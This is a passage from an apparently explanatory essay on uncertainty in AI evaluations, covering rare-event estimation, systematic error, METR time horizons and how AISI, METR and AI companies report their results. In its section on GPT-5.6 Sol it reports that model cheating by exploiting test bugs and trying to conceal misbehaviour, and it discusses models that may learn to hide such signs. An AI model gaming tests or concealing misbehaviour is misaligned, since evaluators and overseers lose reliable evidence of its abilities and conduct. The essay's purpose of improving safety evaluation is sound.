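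They compared two approaches. Importance sampling over inputs searches for strings that produce the token and reweights them by how likely they were to come up. The other approach fits a probability distribution to the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output, and extrapolates. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out a difficulty with this comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling is unbiased in principle, but for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, it often finds no suitable input and returns exactly zero. The few estimates above zero must then be far too high to offset the many zeros, as with the share of harmful answers in 300 trials.

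Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Someone testing a real model does not know the true probabilities and so cannot fit the formula. The adjusted scores therefore do not show how accurate the raw estimates would be for her.

### The shifted-power loss

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that needs no such adjustment. If θ is the true probability and d is the estimate, it is

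L(θ, d) = ∫ (t − θ)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = θ to t = d.

The loss adds up a penalty at every point t between the truth and the estimate. The penalty is the distance from t to the truth, multiplied by a weight that is larger for smaller t. Underestimates involve smaller values of t, so α controls how much worse it is to be too low than too high. With α = 1.5, the loss is almost exactly the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. Above 1.5, the underestimate has the larger loss. The small number ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0, so an estimate of zero gets a large loss instead of an infinite one. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the loss that Wu and Hilton used, and α = 0 gives half the squared error.

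Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by θ^(α − 2) before averaging it over many tokens, so that the result doesn't depend on how rare each token is. An estimate that is ten times too high then produces about the same loss whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

For a true probability of 1 in 10 million and the values of ε from their main experiments, the formula gives these penalties:

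| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94 |
| Zero | 334 | 303,000 |

The loss is proper, meaning that a tester who knows θ does best to report it. If she is unsure of θ, the estimate with the lowest expected weighted loss is E[θ^(α−1)]/E[θ^(α−2)], where E is the average over her posterior. With α = 2 this is the posterior mean. With α = 1.5 it is the posterior median, if her posterior for log θ is normal. For rare events the mean and median can be far apart. If that posterior has a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 10 in θ, the mean is about 14 times the median.

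### How the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one of their own. The main comparison was between two methods that work with activations. Wu and Hilton's method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each observed activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This gives n² combinations from n activations, so the method almost never returns an estimate of zero. But the parts are not independent, and the estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

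The new method fits a distribution to the activations and then divides the rare event into stages, as Eshra and colleagues do with prompts. It grades each point by how far the target token's score is below the leading token's. If each stage keeps half the points, about 30 stages reach a probability of 1 in a billion. The estimate would be unbiased if the fitted distribution were correct and the sampling within each stage were ideal. In practice, the estimates are generally closer to the truth than those from recombination, but they are more scattered, and some are far too low.

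The test covered 256 tokens for each of eight input distributions, on models with one, two and four layers. Under the roughly symmetric loss (α = 1.5), the staged method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination was better. The same reversal appeared with two older measures of error, so the new loss did not cause it.

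In an invented example, one method's estimates have the truth as their median but scatter around it by a factor of 10 (one standard deviation on a log scale). Another method's estimates are typically ten times too high but scatter by only a factor of 4. With α = 1.5, ignoring ε, the average losses are 3.8 and 4.8, so the less biased method is better. With α = 2, they are 13.2 and 1.6, because a few estimates that are far too low dominate the first method's average loss, while the second method's upward bias makes such estimates rarer.

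Parulekar and Liu conclude that developers should choose an estimator based on how harmful each kind of error would be, and that one that overestimates may be preferable for a cautious audit of catastrophic risks. This is right if a developer must use one of the two estimates unchanged. But a developer who wants a safety margin would do better to multiply the less biased estimate by a stated factor. The recombination method overestimates because it makes a false assumption, and the size of its error depends on the model and the token, not on the margin the developer wants.

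The evidence comes from tiny models, random tokens and a single output token. Parulekar and Liu say they have not tested whether these patterns of error persist in modern models. The "true" probabilities used as the reference are also uncertain at the low end. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion would come up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. This is small next to the scatter of the estimates, but it contributes to the measured error for the rarest tokens. Nobody could produce a reference for such rare harms in a frontier model, so a developer could not check whether a method that overestimates for a four-layer model also overestimates for hers.

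### Estimates that involve no sampling

In principle, someone could use the model's weights to work out the probability of a rare output without running the model on random inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, studies a hypothetical program it calls a *heuristic estimator*. The program takes a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, such as partial calculations, and produces a best guess of the quantity's value.

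It is hard to say what would make such a guess good. Because the weights are fixed, the program would give the same number every time, so there are no imagined repetitions over which to define bias or coverage. ARC's paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a different criterion, the *principle of unpredictable errors*, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

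ARC illustrates the idea by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any roots are calculated, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the guess for the sum is 90. Learning that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the guess to 90.5. The next digit will move the guess again, but nobody can predict in which direction. If the guess were likely to rise, it should already have been higher.

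Bayesian estimates have this property because of the *law of iterated expectations*. If H contains all the information in H′ and possibly more, then

E[ E[Y | H] | H′ ] = E[Y | H′].

The average of the better-informed estimates, as seen with less information, equals the current estimate. In the example, the digit of √102 could be anything from 0 to 9, which would put the new guess between 86 and 95, and these ten values average 90.5. ARC's corresponding condition for an estimator G is

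G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it.

ARC is not satisfied with this condition. A program could meet it by recognising questions about its own estimates and copying out the required answer, without improving its other estimates. The condition also refers to the estimator's own code, so it is little help to someone still looking for an estimator.

ARC therefore tried replacing the outer G with a real average over many quantities Y. One version requires the errors to average zero and be uncorrelated with the estimates. An estimator that is right on average for each value it reports, as a posterior mean is under the correct prior, meets both requirements. An estimator that always reports the overall average meets them too, so ARC also asks that the errors be uncorrelated with other useful predictors.

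ARC rejected this version too, because it proved too demanding in two test problems. In one, ARC showed that finding the exact regression weights for combining simple estimates is at least as hard as a well-known logic problem with no known fast solution. In the other, regression could give a negative estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative, while a more sensible way of combining the estimates failed the condition.

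Nobody has yet found a satisfactory formal statement of the principle, or proved that a fast estimator satisfying one exists. Even a full solution would guarantee only that the estimator uses the arguments it is given consistently. If those arguments omit the mechanism behind a rare harm, the estimate can still be far too low. Researchers have made some progress on simpler systems. Parulekar and Liu cite a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues with a sample-free method that can outperform sampling on wide networks with random weights, including for some low-probability events. Those networks are untrained, whereas the harms that concern a developer depend on what the model learned in training.

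## Errors that more runs would not reveal

If the grader in the 300-trial example misses half of all harmful answers, the tester's count estimates θ/2 instead of θ. Her upper bound of 0.99% then applies to θ/2, so the bound on θ is about 2%. With 3,000 clean trials, she would report a bound of 0.1% when the correct one was 0.2%. Her bound would still be wrong by a factor of two, and she could not detect the error from her data.

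This is a *systematic error*, one that stays the same if the same people repeat the same procedure. Confidence intervals, bootstraps and the usual Bayesian intervals leave it out because they reflect only how much results vary between runs or tasks. In the simplest model, an estimate from n runs is

X = θ + b + e,

where b is a fixed offset and e is random noise with variance σ²/n. The mean squared error is b² + σ²/n, and more runs reduce only the second term.

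Suppose a model would pass 60% of tasks with working tools, but a faulty tool lowers this to 55%. With 100 independent trials, a 95% interval from the normal approximation contains 60% about 83% of the time. With 1,000 trials this falls to 11%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero, because the interval has narrowed around 55%. The tester cannot calculate this 5-point bias from her estimator's formula, as she could the bias of a shrinkage rule, because it comes from the way she ran the test.

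### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

An offset can be much larger than the sampling error. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs. The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

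| Cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks it completes within the rules? |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do in the runs where it does not cheat? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks on which it gets a passing score by any means? |

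The first row is METR's standard method. It suits a developer who wants to give the model real work, since she would have to throw away any result obtained by cheating. But a cheating run is little evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly. If the model often could have, the first row understates its ability.

Dropping the cheating runs gives the honest success rate only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it could not. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs removes mostly failures and overstates its ability. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. This helps explain why the upper limit of its estimate was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, even though none of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

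A model that can exploit flaws in a test may be able to exploit flaws elsewhere, and that skill matters for some risks. Counting cheating as success includes the skill in the horizon but measures it poorly, because the horizon is based on how long a person would need to do the task properly. That time has little to do with how hard the flaw was to find.

More runs would not settle how to count the runs in which a model cheats. Suppose that out of ten runs on one task, the model succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. A thousand runs in the same proportions would give the same three rates, each with a narrower interval. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so another tester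 with the same tasks might have found a different rate.

Since METR considered none of the three horizons robust, it relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and concluded that the model would therefore not enable fully automated AI research. Reaching this conclusion requires far less precision than estimating a horizon. But the scores came from the developer, and a model that cheats on one test may cheat on others.

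METR's own tests and incidents reported by OpenAI also showed the model cheating and trying to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. But METR might become more worried if future models show fewer such signs, because those models may have learned to hide them. A clean record would look the same whether a model behaved well or hid its misbehaviour, and METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle which is true.

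### Other analyses of Claude Opus 4.6

Systematic error can also come from the analysis. Alexander Barry's March 2026 study for METR examined how the slope penalty and other reasonable choices would change the horizons, especially Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which the tasks constrain least.

Barry tried eleven other curves and fitting methods. Across the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Much of this variation comes from very short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, but AIs occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts heavily against the fit, so the fitted curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

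A model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, though it did no worse on any task. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. One remedy is to cap the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Several of the fitted curves predicted left-out data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer one over another.

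Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when Barry removed the public tasks, while for most other models it changed by only 5% to 10%. This raises a different concern, because a developer might have included those tasks in a model's training data. The fall came mainly from machine-learning tasks that involve optimising something. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks showed no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at this type of task in general.

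If that is the explanation, the fall to 7 hours 11 minutes reflects sampling error, because another selection of tasks might have contained fewer of this type. METR's bootstrap allows for that kind of error. If the model had trained on the tasks, the longer horizon would contain a systematic error that the bootstrap misses. The successes and failures alone could look the same in both cases.

### Correcting for errors in the task lengths

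The task lengths are uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts by people are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably the ones METR overestimated most, for the same reason that the best of several scores is usually too high. This would make the estimated horizons of the strongest models too long.

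He estimated the size of the effect with a method called *simulation-extrapolation*, or SIMEX. Nobody can remove the noise from the lengths, but anyone can add more and see what happens:

1. Estimate how noisy the lengths already are. Barry used tasks that several people had completed, and tasks with both a guess and a measured time. For the natural logarithm of a length, he put the standard deviation at 0.78/√n for a task with n successful timed attempts and at 1.05 for a guess.
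2. Add random noise whose variance is λ times the existing variance, and fit the horizon again. He did this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Describe how the horizon changes with a curve, here horizon(λ) = horizon(0)·exp(cλ).
4. Extend the curve to λ = −1. The total noise is proportional to 1 + λ, so at this point none would be left.

For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that c is about 0.45 and that doubling the noise variance lengthens the horizon by 57% on average, though in individual simulations the effect ranged from none to more than doubling the horizon. The last step also extends a trend into a region where there can be no data. Barry says he cannot rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

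The table combines the correction with three of the curves. (The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, and I have calculated the figures marked "about" from METR's percentages.)

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 7 h 11 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | About 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | About 5 h 45 min | 5 h 36 min |
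| Weibull | About 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | About 7 h 25 min | 5 h 13 min |

The correction brings the curves much closer together, so noise in the task lengths may explain most of the gap between separate and shared slopes. In a simpler check, capping all task lengths at 8 hours shortened recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

SIMEX assumes that a recorded length is the true length plus an error. When the recorded lengths are guesses, it may be more accurate to treat the true length as the recorded length plus an error. For example, a researcher might write "4 hours" for many similar tasks whose true lengths scatter around that figure. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows for a related quantity that adding noise produces a similar trend with either kind of error. We therefore cannot tell from the trend which kind is present, and SIMEX overcorrects if it is the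 second. We also cannot work out the amount of noise from the AIs' successes and the recorded lengths. It has to be estimated from other data, as Barry did by comparing repeated human attempts.

Other offsets come from conventions. METR averages people's times with the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would make them about 25% longer on average. The times would also have been shorter with faster engineers, and longer if failed attempts had counted as evidence of a task's length. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions about whether horizons measure software ability and assume favourable answers to three, including whether the tasks represent real work and whether the human times are accurate.

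If every model's time horizon is overestimated by the same proportion, such as 25%, the estimated doubling time is still right. But errors that grow with capability make progress look faster than it is. For example, noise in the task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but correcting for it shortens Opus 4.6's by about a third. Most of the longer tasks also have guessed rather than measured human times, so METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that errors in the guesses could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

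### Abilities that a test fails to draw out

Some errors have a known direction. *Elicitation* means drawing out what a model can do, and weak elicitation makes a capability estimate too low. If testers give a model poor tools, too little computing power or unhelpful instructions, it may fail at tasks it could otherwise do.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this in a formal model. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity. If y is the highest level the model can really reach, the estimate ŷ is the highest level at which any test detects an ability. The model excludes false alarms, so ŷ never exceeds y. If tests detect abilities at a constant rate k per unit of severity, then for any level u between 0 and y,

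P(ŷ ≤ u) = exp(−k(y − u)).

The average offset is E[ŷ] − y = −(1 − e^(−ky))/k, which approaches −1/k for a very capable model. At k = 0.5, the tests underestimate the level of a model at level 10 by 2 units on average. If the developer has set a danger threshold at level 5, the tests have an 8% chance of failing to detect that this model has crossed it.

Bova and colleagues also consider what happens if nobody has built good tests for the most severe abilities. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the average understatement at level 10 rises from 2 units to 4.6, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to 41%. Even with k = 2 below level 6, the average understatement is 3.6 units. Repeating the tests does not help, because in their model unchanged tests keep giving the same results. Nobody has measured k for real evaluations, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

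Measurements of real elicitation gaps vary a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites a 2024 finding by METR that on some tasks elicitation made a much larger difference than the version of the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much models gain from more tokens than testers usually allow. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic larger budgets on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly:

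| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

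On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the newer ones. A fixed budget may therefore understate newer models' capability more, and make progress look slower than it is. But this result comes from only 12 problems, and a model gets credit if any of its submissions is correct. In half of the runs, the model was also told whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it, so a user with no answer key would probably gain less.

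METR had tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with its own general scaffolds, and critics suspected that the companies' specialised ones would do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no detectable difference. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon. This is good evidence against a large gain from those two scaffolds, but some other set-up might still draw out more capability.

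A tester therefore cannot apply one standard correction for weak elicitation. She can call her estimate a lower bound only if nothing inflates it. Cheating that METR fails to detect is the kind of false alarm that Bova and colleagues exclude. With GPT-5.6 Sol, weak elicitation would make the estimated horizon too short and undetected cheating would make it too long, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

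### What a second run of the same task can show

Some questions do need more runs of the same tasks. One is whether an AI's risk of failure rises or falls as it works through a task. Several analysts have fitted METR's curve of success against task length as if it were a survival curve in medicine. In February 2026 Toby Ord concluded from such fits that the risk declines as a task goes on.

Zhao shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure for each hour of human working time, and half are hard, with an 80% risk. The risk is constant within every task. The AI succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks and 42.5% of two-hour tasks, so it seems to have a 45% risk of failing in the first hour and, if it gets through that, only a 23% risk in the second. The risk appears to fall because the AI has already failed most of the hard tasks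 in the first hour.

Running each task twice can separate the two explanations. With a constant risk, two runs of a one-hour task offer as many chances to fail as one run of a two-hour task. The chance that both one-hour runs succeed should then equal the chance of success on a two-hour task, and in the example both are 42.5%. If the risk fell during a task, double successes would be rarer than that, and if it rose they would be more common. In Zhao's main model, with S(t) the chance of success on a task of length t, the chance that two runs both succeed is

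S(2^(1/k)·t),

where k is above 1 if the risk rises and below 1 if it falls.

In METR's data, none of the main analyses gave a 95% interval that clearly showed a falling risk. In the first data set, the intervals showed a rising risk for all five frontier models. In the newer data set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The intervals showed a rising risk for nine of ten frontier models when all tasks were included, but for none of them when only tasks that people had been timed on were included.

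The method has systematic errors of its own. If runs launched together share a technical fault, they succeed or fail together more often, which looks like a rising risk. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches where possible. He also had to assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues. He could not test the second assumption with METR's data, however many runs it included, because the test requires the AI to attempt shorter and longer versions of the same task.

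### Ways to allow for an unknown offset

The simplest remedy is to report the range of results from all defensible analyses. For Opus 4.6, the table above gives a range from 5 hours 13 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, and the upper end is METR's published figure. Such a range is useful if every analysis leads to the same decision. It is easy to produce, but it has no probability attached and depends on who decides which analyses are defensible. It also misses any mistake that all the analyses share. For example, METR's slope penalty stayed in its analysis for about a year, and every bootstrap sample included it.

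*Partial identification* replaces the list of analyses with a proof. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the approach as deriving the range of values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, without picking one of them. Its classic example is the worst-case bounds of Manski, the economist who also wrote on as-if optimization. If s is the share of runs with an honest success and c is the share with cheating, the honest success rate p must satisfy

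s ≤ p ≤ s + c,

because the model might have failed or succeeded in all of the cheating runs. In the ten-run example this gives 20% to 70%. More runs would remove the sampling error in the two limits, but not the 50 points between them.

The range narrows if we assume that, without cheating, the model would have done no better in its cheating runs than it did in the others. Then p is at most s/(1 − c), which is 40%. The assumption seems plausible if the model cheats when it is stuck, but less so if it cheats because that is quicker. A tester can publish both ranges and let readers decide whether to accept the assumption.

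Worst-case bounds are often very wide. If a grader cannot classify 5 of the 300 answers and the rest are harmless, the tester must allow for five harmful answers, and her exact 95% upper bound rises from 0.99% to about 3.5%. The approach also needs an outcome with known limits, as *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes of Manski's 1990 bounds. A success rate must lie between 0% and 100%, but a time horizon can be arbitrarily long. The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are not proven limits either, because extra successes on short tasks can lower a fitted horizon.

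A Bayesian can instead put a prior on the offset. Suppose a tester estimates a horizon of 12 hours, with sampling error of a factor of 2 in each direction. She also believes that her method overstates horizons and that the true value is 70% of what she measures, give or take a factor of 1.5. If both errors are normal on a log scale and she has no other information, her estimate becomes 8.4 hours, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 18.7 hours. With unlimited tasks, the interval would still run from 5.6 to 12.6 hours.

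Putting a prior on the offset gives a usable answer where worst-case bounds may not, but the offset can't be estimated from the data separately from the horizon, so the answer is only as good as the prior. Past evaluations could help set it. If later testers typically raised scores by 10 points with better elicitation, 10 points is a reasonable starting estimate for the next model.

All of these methods require the tester to think of the error first. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for errors nobody has thought of, in estimates of very unlikely disasters. If A means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, the probability of an event H is

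P(H) = P(H | A)·P(A) + P(H | not A)·P(not A).

With the prior based on earlier models, a clean 300-trial test left a 0.03% probability that the harm rate exceeds 1%. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 5% chance that the evaluation is unsound, and that the probability would be 20% if it is. The total probability is then 1.03%, of which 1 percentage point comes from the possibility that the evaluation is unsound. The developer, who withholds a model above 4.76%, would still release it, but the regulator, whose threshold is 0.5%, would not. A possible flaw matters most when the original estimate is very low, because the percentage point it adds does not shrink when the test finds less harm.

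Both the 5% and the 20% are guesses. The 5% should also be the tester's probability after she sees the results, and a clean result can raise it. Suppose she starts with a 5% suspicion that the grader never flags anything. A broken grader would certainly produce a clean result, while a working one would produce one 62% of the time under the same prior, so her suspicion should rise to 7.8%.

The evaluator can test the grader on 20 answers she knows to be harmful, which is better than estimating the probability that it is faulty. A grader that never flags anything will fail at once. One that misses half of all harmful answers has about a one-in-a-million chance of catching all 20, provided the test answers are as hard to recognise as the model's own.

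## How uncertainty is reported for single evaluations

A check of the grader or a second analysis helps other people only if the evaluator publishes it. Evaluators report uncertainty in different ways. Some publish only a count, some an interval or a lower bound, and some only a phrase such as "low risk".

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives mostly counts and averages, while its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives time horizons with error bands. In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, and reported both an interval and a worst case.

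AI companies describe a new model and its tests in a *system card*. System cards contain many scores, but the conclusion about risk is usually a category. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach its "High" level for cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. Neither company gave a probability for its conclusion.

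| Evaluation | Main result | Stated range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos Preview on a simulated network | 3 of 10 attempts completed | Fewest to most steps completed | The runs AISI made |
| AISI, cyber time horizons | 80% horizon for each model | 50% and 95% bootstrap bands | Choice of tasks, and runs |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 50% horizon of 2 h 42 min | 95% interval, 75 to 350 min | Choice of tasks, and runs |
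| METR, Mythos Preview | 50% horizon of at least 16 h | 95% interval, 8.5 to 55 h | Choice of tasks, and runs |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below "High" in cybersecurity | None | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Need for stricter safeguards not ruled out | None | – |

### Three attempts out of ten

AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave no interval for this success rate.

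For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 6.7% to 65%. An attacker who can try ten times has a 50% chance of at least one success at the lower end and is almost certain to succeed at the upper end. Reporting only the count doesn't show readers that both rates are compatible with the data.

AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access. That conclusion hardly depends on this interval, because a single genuine success is enough to support it. The interval matters for judging how often an attack would work, or whether one model is better than another.

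For example, AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The exact interval is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one. If both versions had the same chance of success and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, the newer version would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. A second network, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

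AISI also charts the average number of steps completed, with a band from the worst run to the best. The band looks like a confidence interval, but more runs never narrow it, whereas they usually narrow a confidence interval. If n runs are independent, the chance that one more falls outside the band is at most 2/(n + 1), because it would have to be the lowest or the highest of all n + 1. AISI did 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so this limit rises from 12.5% to 33% past 10 million tokens, even though the shading is the same.

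None of these ranges covers performance on other networks, a limitation AISI describes in words. Its simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This makes the results look better than they would be against real defences. The limit of 100 million tokens has the opposite effect, since AISI expects that the model would do better with more.

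### Results at the limit of a test

METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview came with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" means that the estimate lay in a range where METR's tasks no longer give reliable measurements. The 16 hours is not a lower confidence limit, since the interval extends well below it.

METR (2026) reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, but a different selection of tasks could have given one below 16 hours. The result is therefore less certain than the reading of a scale that stops at 150 kilograms, where a needle at the stop means the person weighs at least that much. The lower end of METR's interval has more data behind it than the upper end, because the enlarged suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer, but only five of these took at least 16 hours.

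The result is therefore more useful for some decisions than for others. A developer who would add safeguards to any model with a horizon above 8 hours has enough information to add them. A developer who would withhold a model with a horizon above 40 hours learns very little, because 40 hours lies inside the interval, in the part METR considers unreliable. Most safety questions are like the second case, because they concern whether an ability stays below some level.

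Even the lower end of METR's interval depends on the analysis. In Barry's study for METR (2026), the least favourable analysis reduced the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 5. The same proportional reduction would lower Mythos Preview's estimate from 16 hours to about 7, which is below METR's interval.

AISI had a similar problem with its cyber tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. It therefore allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which lowers the success rates enough to calculate a horizon for most models. But even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, so the upper ends of their error bands are very high.

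The limit makes models comparable over time, but it also changes the estimand. AISI states its estimand unusually completely. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's own set-up, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's suite. Quoting only "16 minutes" would understate what the model can do with a larger budget.

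AISI also checked how much its estimate of the trend depends on any single model. In February 2026 it estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The full uncertainty is wider than this range. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate had been 8 months, and the next two models it reported on showed faster progress than either estimate implied.

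### An argument from an upper bound

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how to reach a conclusion without a precise horizon. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months in either of two ways: by speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or by acquiring the resources to survive and copy themselves without human help. It argued in four steps:

1. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This fitted the trend of earlier models.
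2. METR simulated many combinations of current horizon and growth rate with a bootstrap. It started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had had an equally capable model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.
3. Other ways of extrapolating gave different results, but METR believed that most of them stayed below 20 hours.
4. A horizon of 20 hours would still be too short for either danger, because agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks.

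An argument that a result falls below a ceiling suits a decision about risk, because an error matters only if it could push the result past that ceiling. METR could therefore test its conclusion by checking how far each doubtful choice would move the time horizon. Counting 14 cheating runs as successes raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven apparently faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Making both changes raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning.

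That last interval deserves more attention than METR gave it, because its upper limit for the existing model, 17.4 hours, is already higher than the worst case METR projected for April 2026. In the main analysis, the projected worst case is 2.3 times the model's current upper limit. Applying the same factor to 17.4 hours gives about 40 hours, twice METR's ceiling of 20 hours. METR had good reasons not to adopt this combination. It considered the cheating unambiguous, and it had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, which biases the horizon upward. But a reader who disagreed with METR on both points could not rely on that ceiling.

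METR also checked whether its tasks could measure such long horizons. It combined the best performance of any agent on each task into one imaginary agent. Even that agent's horizon was below 20 hours. It was about 10 hours with all the tasks included and 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty ones.

METR gave no interval for other parts of the argument. It assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that it could not verify, such as OpenAI's claim that it had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. METR also worked quickly. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, so METR collected new ones, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

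By April 2026, METR had tested a later model, Mythos Preview, and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours, which exceeds the projected worst case. This suggests that the projected worst case was not very extreme. The comparison is rough and does not refute METR's bound, which concerned OpenAI's models and the older task suite. Switching to the new suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half.

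### Words for risk

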